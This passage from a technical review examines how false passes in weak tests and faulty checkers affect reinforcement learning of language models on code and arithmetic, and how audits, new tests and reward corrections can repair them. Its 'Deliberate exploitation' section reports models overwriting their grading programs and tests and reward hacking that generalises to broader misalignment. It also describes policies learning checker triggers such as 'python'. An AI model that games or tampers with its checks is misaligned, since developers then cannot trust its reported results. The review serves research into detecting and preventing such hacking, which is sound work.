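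The shares of correct patches and false passes might not grow in proportion. According to Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of correct solution earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. Their derivation uses only the rewards, so it should apply equally to a wrong patch that the tests always accept. Suppose the 37 correct patches are spread evenly over four approaches and the 13 false passes are all alike. Each correct approach then starts at about 9% and the false pass at 13%, so the false pass would eventually crowd out the correct approaches.

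This theory treats each task separately, but a real model applies what it learns on one task to others. Tests on other tasks that catch a dropped argument can therefore make the false pass less likely. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs on repository tasks, the share of false passes stayed roughly steady. The researchers had written stronger tests for some of the tasks, and these rejected about 19% of the passing patches there throughout training.

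*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compares random checker errors with a systematic one. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with different checkers and measured how much of the improvement from a perfect checker each one preserved. Flipping 10% of verdicts at random preserved 91% of that improvement in one run and 106% in another. A checker that checked only the answer's format preserved 30% and 16%, while the model learned to use the right format 97% of the time.

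But the two checkers also differ in their error rates. The format check accepts about 93% of the untrained model's wrong answers, so its J is only about 0.07, and learning would be slow even if its errors were random. Researchers need to control both the pattern and the rate of errors to separate their effects.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could add errors of their choice to the checker's results and still measure true accuracy at every step. They trained for up to 500 steps, with four attempts per sum. They set the difficulty so that both models began with about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect checker.

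Some of the added errors were random flips. Others followed a rule. One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formula marker, and others accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one or contained a particular word. The table shows each model's accuracy on new sums after training:

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
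| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% | delay |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

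*Delay* means that accuracy stays below that of a clean run for much of training but ends at a similar level. The term understates the loss in some cases, since OLMo ended at only about 80% when the checker rejected half of the correct answers at random.

Systematic false rejections caused little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. Models can only avoid the rejections if there is some way around the rule. If a checker rejects every answer to a class of questions, the model can learn nothing from those questions.

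In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then levels off well below that of a clean run. When the checker accepted near misses, the false-pass rate reached almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then received the same reward, so the advantages vanished and training stalled.

In a *collapse*, accuracy falls, here almost to zero. The models began to write Python-like code and make up its output, since nothing ran the code. They did not just add "python" to otherwise normal answers. Answers with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic.

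The pattern held over three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words by how well the behaviour that comes with each word fits the real task. They first compute every answer's advantage A* from correct labels. For a trigger t, such as a word or phrase, they then average A* over the set S of answers that contain it:

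$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

A trigger phrase's *conditional advantage* is the average advantage of the answers that contain it. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct one has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger phrase that appears in two correct answers and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of +0.33, while one that appears in one correct answer and two wrong ones has −0.33.

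The researchers then trained a separate OLMo model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
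| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive value tended to produce a plateau, because they spread along with correct arithmetic. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same negative value but led to opposite outcomes. The rarer one disappeared before the policy could exploit it, so training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. The more common one became dominant, and the model repeated its instructions without giving an answer.

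A policy can exploit a checker's error only if it sometimes produces output that triggers the error. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so a checker that accepted every answer containing that word made no errors on its output, and training went normally. This is another reason not to rely on a false-pass rate measured on a different model.

### When a smaller error does more harm

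Even for a single model, a lower false-pass rate at the start doesn't guarantee a better result. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted answers close to the right one and halved its range of acceptable errors, so that it allowed either overestimates or underestimates, but not both. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model steadily in one direction, while a two-sided range does not.

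An incomplete fix may be a one-sided error in this sense, because it always handles fewer cases than the issue requires. Whether the comparison holds for code is an open question.

The effect also depends on how reliably the error occurs. When a wrong answer containing "python" passed only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. At that rate, a wrong answer with the trigger earns an average reward of 0.5, less than the 1 for a correct answer. If the trigger always works, as a gap in a task's tests does, both earn 1.

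A collection of tasks can still weaken the incentive to make a mistake if some of its tests catch that mistake and others miss it. The experiment only roughly matches this case, because its checker's errors were randomised separately for each attempt. In a real collection, a weak test misses the same mistake on every attempt at its task, and a policy that recognises weakly tested repositories could behave differently in them.

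The researchers also tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker for one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau mostly into a delay. In the "python" case, training still collapsed at this rate, only a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse took a perfect checker every second step.

The models usually kept the trigger after this treatment, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Because the faulty checker still accepted almost everything, its steps provided almost no training signal, and the models learned almost entirely from the steps graded by the correct checker. Similarly, a policy trained with occasional strong tests could keep a habit that the weak tests accept, as long as the habit doesn't make its patches wrong.

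### From arithmetic to repositories

The arithmetic experiments show that systematic false passes can stop or reverse learning in cases where random ones only slow it, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens with code. In those experiments, a single word was enough to earn the reward on every sum, so the policy had one easy trick to learn. In repository tasks, the gaps in the tests differ from task to task, and a wrong patch must still pass the fail-to-pass tests. The policy can learn a general trick only if many gaps share a pattern, for instance if tests rarely cover more than the reported case.

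Conditional advantage roughly indicates what such a pattern might do. In the verifier derivation, patches like A were correct 60% of the time, and patches like B, which handle only the reported case, were correct 20% of the time. If the policy writes both equally often, B has a conditional advantage of (0.2 − 0.4)/0.49, or about −0.41. In the arithmetic experiments, common triggers with negative conditional advantage caused collapse. But answers with "python" earned their reward without any real arithmetic, while a patch like B has to fix at least part of the bug. That makes it more like the near misses, so a plateau seems more likely than collapse.

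The arithmetic results probably apply more directly to a trained verifier than to tests, because the same verifier scores every task. If it favours confident language, that cue works on every task, much as "Certainly" did. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which generic openings to a line of reasoning could trigger false passes from a language model judge. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues saw a milder version when they replaced MBPP's tests with a four-billion-parameter judge. In a single run, the policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871.

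Errors that a policy cannot exploit seem to do less damage. Gupta and Joshi count the natural false passes on short programming problems among these errors, because these passes inflated the training reward without measurably reducing accuracy. They also include the errors in Zhu and Kang's experiments, which used a model's wrong answers as reference answers to mathematics questions. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

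In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The survey isn't fully independent support for Egashira and colleagues' account, because it adopts their distinction between random and systematic errors. Its evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checker errors in agentic tasks, but their survey only covers work up to September 2026, and Zhang and colleagues published such a study in November.

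### Deliberate exploitation

The worst results occur when a policy can interfere with the grading. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its solutions to coding problems. It eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems properly. In another, two of eight models learned during reinforcement learning to overwrite the tests.

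A small amount of bad training data can make a model more likely to hack during reinforcement learning. In the same study, researchers first trained six models to imitate trajectories, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A developer who keeps every trajectory that passes the tests could include such examples in the training data.

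Exploitation can also be common in repository tasks. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen Team's monitoring and task filter nearly eliminated hacked solutions and raised the share of benchmark tasks that the agent resolved honestly from 40.2% to 60.5%. The agent's total resolve rate, including hacked solutions, fell from about 69% to 61%, so it would have looked worse to anyone who saw only the test results.

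According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become broadly misaligned, meaning that it also acts against its developers' intentions in other settings. The same paper argues that natural false passes lack the "cheating semantics" behind that result. A model rewarded for rewriting its tests may learn that cheating is acceptable in general. Rewarding a model that overlooked `into=` by mistake could make it more careless with optional arguments, but it involves no deception for the model to generalise from.

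This argument is plausible, but the paper includes no test of it. Some false passes also fall between the two cases. An agent might notice that its patch is incomplete and submit it anyway because the visible tests pass. An agent that never noticed the problem could submit an identical patch, and both would earn the same reward.

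## Repairing the labels

A developer who finds false passes in a training set can add tests that reject them, relabel the individual patches, drop the affected tasks, or keep the labels and correct the training formula. Adding tests takes the most work, but the tests also grade every patch the policy writes later. Relabelling only corrects the labels of existing patches, which is enough for filtering trajectories or training a verifier, but in reinforcement learning a reviewer would have to judge new patches at every step. Dropping tasks is simple but wastes data, and correcting the formula takes almost no work.

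### Writing a test for a wrong patch

The procedure starts with a wrong patch that passes the existing tests. A language model, or less often a person, writes a new test meant to expose the error. The test joins the suite only if the gold patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. For the pandas task, a test could call `to_dict` with `into=OrderedDict` and check the type of the result. The gold patch would pass, and the patch that ignores `into=` would fail.

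Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests against wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Six failures that Rajan examined all came from mistakes in the test, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documented behaviour. If a developer added such a test without first running it on the gold patch, it would probably reject every correct patch as well, and the task would never produce a reward.

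Rajan at first had a model judge whether each new test would block the wrong patch, instead of running the test on that patch. Later runs settled 42 of the cases in which the test had passed the gold-patch check and the model had predicted it would work. The model was wrong in 16 of them (38%), each time because the wrong patch also passed the new test. In a version without the gold-patch check, the model judged seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed one. Gupta and Joshi's survey still gives an earlier figure, nine of 11 tasks repaired for $3.60, which was based on the model's judgements.

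Eight tasks are too few to estimate a repair rate, and errors in Rajan's scripts affected some of the runs. One script silently discarded any part of a patch that could not be applied to the code, then ran the tests anyway. A repair script should stop if a patch doesn't apply in full.

The procedure succeeds more often when both runs are required. Rajan extended the SWE-smith audit to the remaining trajectories, which raised the number of wrong patches from 60 to 324, and obtained a working test for 290 of them. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. This result is compatible with the high failure rate of single tests, because the system can discard a bad test and write another.

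### When the new test is too specific

A test can pass on the gold patch, fail on a wrong one and still reject correct patches. Liu and colleagues give an example from the original tests of WALinuxAgent, a program for Linux machines on Microsoft's cloud. According to the issue, the program's help text omits the option `-show-configuration`. The gold patch adds it, but also makes `usage()` return the text instead of printing it, and the test checks the returned text. A patch that adds the option to the printed text resolves the issue but receives no reward. If a model had written this test as a repair, running it on the gold patch and a wrong patch would not have revealed the problem.

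Such a test removes a false pass but adds false rejections. In the rough SWE-Gym proportions used earlier, 100 attempts produce 37 correct patches, 13 false passes and 50 failures. If a new test catches all 13 false passes but also rejects 12 of the correct patches, the share of passing patches that are wrong drops from 26% to zero. But J, the gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong patches, also falls, from 0.79 to 0.68. By this measure, the repair helps only if the test rejects fewer than eight of the 37 correct patches. J is a rough guide here because it describes random errors. Someone who only filters trajectories might still accept the test, since every trajectory they keep would be correct.

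The remedy is to run each new test on correct patches that solve the problem differently from the gold patch. Zhang and colleagues built this check into their rule for SWE-Gym-Verified. They turned the scripts that had exposed false passes into tests. They kept a test only if it failed on the false pass it targeted and passed on the old code, the gold patch and every other passing patch not counted as a false pass, of which there had to be at least one. They then ran the tests on half of the patches that had passed during a training run, and deleted any test that rejected a patch unless both models had labeled that patch incorrect. A separate model reviewed 30 of the remaining rejections, and its verdicts matched all of them.

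This left 493 tests on 143 tasks. These tests reject 264 of the 484 known false passes. Another 81 tasks with a false pass received no new tests, usually because every passing patch except the gold patch was a false pass, which left no other correct patch to check whether a test was fair. The rule also discards any test that rejects an undetermined patch, even if that patch is wrong.

The new tests also catch fewer of the mistakes that appear later. Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled passing patches from the other half of the training patches and found 87 false passes. The new tests reject 22 of these. Since 45 of the 87 are on tasks without new tests, the new tests catch 22 of the remaining 42, or about half. Neither these tests nor the audit that supplied them targets incomplete fixes.

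### Repair on a larger scale

Liu and colleagues applied a looser rule to many more tasks. For each of the 5,351 tasks whose tests had accepted a deliberately wrong patch, they gave an agent the issue, the gold patch and editable copies of the tests. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the repository's established public behaviour. The agent was told not to test private helper functions, call counts or wording specific to the gold patch. The new suite then had to pass on the gold patch and fail on the old code.

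The agent produced an accepted suite for 4,909 tasks (91.7%). For most of the others, it left the tests unchanged because it judged them adequate after all, and the remaining failures were mostly technical. Some repairs were tiny. For example, one original test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which accepts any non-empty list, not just a list with one entry, because the second argument is only the message to print on failure. The agent replaced it with a comparison against the exact list.

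However, comparing the gold patch with the old code only repeats the admission check. Liu and colleagues did not require the new suite to reject a wrong patch, so it is unknown how many of the 4,909 changed suites catch the error that prompted the repair. On 114 of these tasks, the agent wrote new tests that never entered the graded set, so the reward may not have changed.

The team later added the missing check, but has run it on only 20 tasks. One of them is to make doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code examples in documentation, accept whole directories. A wrong patch searches directories only for `.md` and `.rst` files, ignoring the file types the user has configured, and it passed all 49 original tests. One new test configures a different file type and checks that doccmd processes files of that type. The patch fails this test and two other new ones.

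| Condition for keeping new tests | Rajan | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold patch passes | yes | yes | yes |
| Known wrong patch fails | yes | yes | on 20 tasks, after training |
| Other plausible patches pass | no | yes | no |
| Result | tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches | 264 of 484 false passes rejected | 4,909 of 5,351 suites changed |

Liu and colleagues have no correct alternative patches, so they rely on the agent's instructions to keep the tests fair. Some of the suites are probably too specific. Yu and colleagues took a similar precaution and still found unfair tests on 53 of 500 tasks. Rajan's tests carry a similar risk. They reject 31 of 437 passing patches on eight tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. Reviewers have confirmed that 12 of these are wrong, but nobody has reviewed the other 19.

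A strict test can also be made fair by adding the requirement it checks to the issue. Zhang and colleagues tried this on SWE-Gym tasks whose original tests rejected correct patches. Of 588 attempts to add the missing requirement, they accepted 184, after checking among other things that the addition didn't give away the solution. On one task from moto, a single added sentence raised the base model's passes from zero to seven of eight. The same approach could work for added tests, but the issue would be more detailed than one a real user would write.

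### The price of an audit, and of dropping tasks

Zhang and colleagues estimate that language models cost at least $1.30 per audited task. This figure excludes some of the agents' work but includes the search for false rejections. It is modest compared with the cost of training, which took 168 to 401 GPU-hours per run. Rajan's check of 384 patches from Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51. Human work is much more expensive. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, about 50 minutes each. Rajan's attacks still got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark.

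Dropping every weak task avoids the work of writing tests, but it would remove 30% of Liu and colleagues' tasks and about half of the tasks in the SWE-Gym audit that have any passing patch. It also still requires an audit, since false passes can't be identified from a task's pass rate.

Dropping a task makes most sense when it has no reliable gold patch. Liu and colleagues found 307 tasks that had both weak tests and a gold patch that doesn't fully fix the issue. They did not try to strengthen these tests, because a test can be wrong even if a faulty gold patch passes it.

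### Relabelling and doubtful patches

Reviewers often disagree about individual patches. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 705 of the 1,854 passing patches incorrect, and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 1,088 incorrect. Both models labeled 656 patches incorrect, and only one model did so for another 481, about a quarter of all the passing patches. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50, compared with 0.58 for Rajan's two reviewing models on the SWE-smith patches.

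A developer can drop these doubtful patches, give them less weight in training, or label them with a number between 0 and 1. The effect on a verifier follows from the earlier derivation, in which the best-fitting score for a kind of patch is its average label. Of 100 patches like B, which handle only the reported case, 84 pass and only 20 are correct. Suppose reviewers are unsure about all 84 of the passing ones and about none of the patches like A. A's score then stays at 0.64, while B's depends on the treatment:

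| Treatment of the 84 doubtful passes | Verifier's score for B |
|---|---|
| Keep the label 1 | 0.84 |
| Keep the label 1 at half weight | 0.72 |
| Drop them | 0 |
| Label them 0.24 | 0.20 |

Giving the doubtful passes half weight is not enough to put B below A. Dropping them is enough, but then only the 16 failures remain, and the verifier learns that patches like B are never correct. This happens because reviewers examined only passing patches, so dropping the doubtful ones removes only positive examples. Labeling them 0.24 gives the right score because 20 of the 84 passing patches, or 24%, are correct.

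Nobody knows in advance what share of the disputed patches is correct. The human check in the SWE-Gym audit covered patches on which the two models agreed, so it doesn't measure that share. Labelling every disputed patch 0.5 would be a guess. A developer could have people judge a random sample of the disputed patches and use the share they find correct as the label for the rest.

Intermediate values behave differently as rewards. The previous section's group of eight had three correct patches, one false pass and four failures. If a reviewer doubts the false pass and its reward drops from 1 to 0.5, its advantage falls from +1.00 to +0.13, and that of the correct patches rises to +1.21. In the group whose only two passes are false, lowering both rewards to 0.5 leaves their advantages at +1.73, because their distance from the mean halves and so does the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.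 Removing the two attempts works better here, because only the six failures remain and their advantages are all zero.

Some evidence weighs against removing every doubtful success. *FAPO*, a study of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, finds that rewarding correct answers reached by guessing or skipping steps helps a model improve quickly early in training, even though the model also learns to guess and skip steps. An incomplete fix may likewise contain steps worth learning, though the comparison is loose because the answers in that study were at least correct.

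### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, a developer can correct the reward without finding out which labels are wrong. Let R be the observed reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let f and r again be the false-pass and false-rejection rates. The corrected reward is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - f}{1 - f - r}$$

A correct patch passes with probability 1 − r, so its average observed reward is 1 − r and its average corrected reward is (1 − r − f)/(1 − f − r) = 1. A wrong patch passes with probability f, so its average corrected reward is (f − f)/(1 − f − r) = 0. These averages equal the rewards a perfect checker would give. The result holds only if f and r are known constants that sum to less than 1.

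With f = 0.21 and r = 0, a pass still earns 1 and a failure earns −0.21/0.79, or about −0.27. A wrong patch receives 1 about 21% of the time and −0.27 otherwise, so its average reward is zero. The correction is less useful with a poor checker, because dividing by a small 1 − f − r magnifies the random variation in the rewards.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction. The formula multiplies every reward in the group by the same positive number, a = 1/(1 − f − r), and adds the same constant b. The group's average therefore becomes aR̄ + b and its standard deviation aσ, so

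$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{(aR_i + b) - (a\bar{R} + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma} = A_i$$

In a group with four passes and four failures, the rewards 1 and −0.27 give advantages of +1 and −1, just as 1 and 0 do.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, propose two ways around this. The first uses the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With that variant, the corrected reward gives the same average update as a perfect checker. The second keeps the division but replaces the observed standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the checker's errors. To get the estimate, they subtract the variance those errors add from the variance of the corrected rewards. In a small group the result is rough and can be negative, so they set a minimum.

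The replacement matters most on hard tasks, where few attempts are correct. With f = 0.21 and r = 0, checker errors shrink the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts to 81% of what it would be without them if half the attempts are correct, but to 40% if only 5% are.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate one pair of rates for the whole dataset. They set aside a fifth of the problems, damage half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and count the checker's mistakes. Because the same pair applies to every task, their version without the division multiplies every advantage by the same factor, 1/(1 − f − r). This changes neither the order of the attempts nor the relative weight of the tasks. It strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so weakening that penalty might have much the same effect.

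The experiments used models of up to four billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. For the version that keeps the division, Qwen3-0.6B solved the following shares of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with two different reward models:

| Training | Reward model with f = 0.22, r = 0.32 | Reward model with f = 0.02, r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.5% | 72.4% |
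| Corrected reward only | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Corrected reward and standard deviation | 79.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues say the drop to 72.8% confirms that both corrections are necessary. But by the algebra above, correcting only the reward should leave training unchanged, so the 3.7-point gap is probably variation between runs. The full correction gained about 2.7 and 2.8 points, less than that gap, so these results are weak evidence that it works. On short programs, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the correction without the division added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

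Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same corrected reward, which they call the backward correction. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, they apply it after GRPO's normalisation, so the normalisation doesn't cancel it. Cai, Wang and colleagues also derive a forward correction, which reweights the terms of the update and needs only the false-rejection rate, r. With weights of r for a pass and r − 1 for a failure, a correct attempt has an average weight of (1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0, and a wrong one has an average weight of −(1 − f − r), where f is the false-acceptance rate. The unknown f therefore changes the size of the update but not its direction.

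Cai and colleagues estimate r during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers the main checker rejected. This suits mathematics, where checkers often reject a correct answer because of its format. Weak tests mostly make the opposite error and accept wrong patches. With r = 0, the weights above become 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure, so the policy learns only from its failures, and a false pass still has the same weight as a correct patch.

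### Why constant rates do not describe weak tests

All of these corrections calculate the reward from the test result and some average rates, so two patches for the same task with the same test result always receive the same corrected reward. The correct `to_dict` patch and the one that ignores `into=` both pass every time, so both get a reward of 1 in the example above. The formula is right on average over many random errors, but averaging doesn't remove the error when the same wrong patch passes on every attempt.

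Error rates for each task would not help GRPO either, because all attempts in a group are at the same task and share the same rates. The correction would still cancel out, or would only change how much the task counts. It can favour correct patches within a group only if the rates differ between kinds of patch. In the earlier example, f is 0.1 for patches like A and 0.8 for patches like B. Using 0.21 for both gives wrong patches like B an average reward of about 0.75 instead of 0. With the right rate for each kind, a failing patch like B would get a reward of −4, and the average rewards would be 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, their true chances of being correct.

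But someone would have to identify each kind of mistake and measure its f, which would take about as much auditing as relabelling would. If the tests never catch a kind of mistake, f = 1 and r = 0, so the formula divides by zero.

The error rates also change during training. Rad and colleagues allow for this in their theory, but a correction based on rates measured once doesn't. Rates measured on answers with deliberately inserted bugs may be wrong from the start, since these bugs can be easier to detect than an agent's own mistakes.

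*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of checkers used as rewards, also calls the constant-rate model incomplete because real checker errors are systematic. The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed in those experiments even when it used the true error rates. In their survey, they found no test of either of Cai and colleagues' corrections, or of El Mansouri and colleagues' method, on false passes that a policy can learn to exploit.

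## Training on short programs with weak and strong tests

If false passes harm a policy, training it on the same tasks with stronger tests should produce a better one. Researchers have made this comparison with short, self-contained programs, which take far fewer resources to grade than repository patches. The most careful experiment found almost no difference in ability between the resulting models, while several studies of competitive programming report gains of a few points from stronger tests.

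### The same tasks, two sets of tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 tasks from MBPP. Each task comes with about three tests, and the EvalPlus project has generated about 105 more per task. Programs earned the reward by passing the original tests in half of the runs and the extra tests in the other half. Both halves used the same tasks, GRPO settings, 400 training steps and five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analysis before collecting the data. Under the preregistered rule, the weak original tests would count as acceptable if they lowered performance by less than 1.5 percentage points.

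The final models attempted 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, all graded with the extra tests. Models trained on the strong tests had a pass rate 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the weak tests. The 95% upper bound on this gap is 0.75 points, half the permitted margin. The average gap also stayed within the margin for two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, although Llama's interval for the MBPP tasks alone extended beyond it.

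Training raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and about 1.6 on HumanEval, so a loss at the bound of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that benefit. The experiment therefore rules out a large absolute loss, but weak tests could still have prevented a fair part of what the model might have learned.

The weak tests inflated the training reward. Programs earned it 8.37 points more often than under the strong tests, so anyone who watched only the reward would have thought the model trained with weak tests was better.

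### What the weak tests rewarded

Over the five runs, 2,821 of the rewarded programs (about 15%) passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, so Chuyifei Zhang classified all 2,821 under written rules and judged 47.57% of them to be wrong. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 36% to 60%, because a few tasks account for many of the programs.

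Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. EvalPlus took the expected answers from a reference solution that has a bug, so the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1. A correct program fails 48 of that task's 102 extra tests. Other extra tests supply decimal numbers where the task specifies integers, enforce a convention that isn't in the task description, or reject slow but correct programs.

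The share of real bugs fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as the rules covered more of these faults. The share was 45% for DeepSeek-Coder and 63% for Llama, but the Llama programs were checked the least.

The strong tests are therefore flawed too. Only about 7% of the programs that the weak tests rewarded had a confirmed bug, and the strong tests would have rejected a similar number that had none. The experiment in effect compares a reward with false passes to one with false rejections, and the harm from the false rejections may have cancelled part of the benefit of catching more bugs.

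### Finding the weak tasks before training

A check that takes little compute predicted which tasks would have a higher share of false passes. Before training, Chuyifei Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and ran both sets of tests on them. Each task's score was the share that failed the extra tests among programs that passed the original ones. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement) with the share of false passes among the task's rewarded programs during training. Adjusting for task difficulty hardly changed the result, and the correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70.

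The check flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Eighteen tasks accounted for about half of all the rewarded programs that failed, so a developer could remove many false passes by repairing a few sets of tests. On some of those eighteen tasks, however, the extra tests are wrong.

A clean result is less informative than a flagged one. Sixteen samples often miss a rare error, so false passes appeared during training on 74 tasks that the check had not flagged. The check also requires a stronger set of tests for comparison, which repository tasks usually lack. For those tasks, a developer would have to audit a sample of the untrained model's passing patches instead.

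### Errors the model already made

The share of false passes among rewarded programs stayed roughly steady, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It was also steady for Llama and fell for DeepSeek-Coder. No drift towards wrong programs that the tests always accept appeared, though such drift is possible under the theory of fixed errors.

The reward did give the policy an opportunity to drift. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to false passes. The figures for the other two models were 13.7% and 13.9%. On the weakest tasks, where all the untrained model's passes had been false, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct program, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks.

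To find out where the errors came from, Chuyifei Zhang sampled new programs from the three untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent false passes. On nine of these tasks, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'. Other ways of counting give seven or ten tasks. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made, and that training did not teach them new ones. The largest persistent group contained 55 confirmed wrong programs, all different, and a search for deliberate tricks found none.

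Longer runs of 800 steps with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama also showed no growth. This is good evidence for DeepSeek-Coder but weak evidence for Llama, because a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

The small number of attempts may explain much of the stability. The published counts imply that each 400-step run graded 6,400 programs in 800 groups of eight, so each training task came up only about three times. A policy therefore had little chance to learn that a particular wrong program passes a particular task's tests. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, the same trick earned the reward on every sum.

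### Signs of harm behind the average

Because an average over 292 tasks can hide harm on a few of them, Chuyifei Zhang applied the same check to the 128 new MBPP tasks and found 47 with weak original tests. On these 47, the models trained with strong tests finished 1.60 points ahead of those trained with weak tests and led in all five seeds. There was no real difference on the other 81. One possible reason for the gap is that the models trained with weak tests kept making the kinds of errors that such tests miss.

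This evidence is much weaker than the main result. The split was not preregistered, and five tasks account for 60% of the gap. DeepSeek-Coder showed a gap of 1.39 points in the opposite direction, and Llama's gap was in the expected direction but too uncertain to add much support.

The main result may not carry over to larger models, whose false passes can be harder to recognise. In a separate exploratory test, the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them. It distinguished the small models' confirmed false passes from correct programs with an AUC of 0.89, but only 0.62 for programs it had written itself. The two sets contain different programs, so model size may not be the only cause of the gap. The result may also not carry over to repository tasks, which are longer than MBPP tasks and leave more room for a patch to be partly right.

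### Gains on contest problems

Competitive programming problems require a program that is correct and fast enough on large inputs. Contest sites usually keep their official tests private, so people who build training datasets have to generate their own. In TACO, one such dataset, a language model writes the test inputs directly.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, also had a model write programs that generate inputs, including large or unusual ones meant to break slow or careless solutions. They ran human-written solutions to get the expected outputs. They then tried the new tests, HardTests, and TACO's tests on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and checked the results against official tests or the contest sites' verdicts. Averaged over four difficulty levels, 39% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong, compared with 21% for HardTests. On the hardest problems,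 the shares were 82% and 44%.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and took the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps. The evaluation used 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of contest problems:

| Qwen3-4B | Single attempts that pass | Problems solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
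| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

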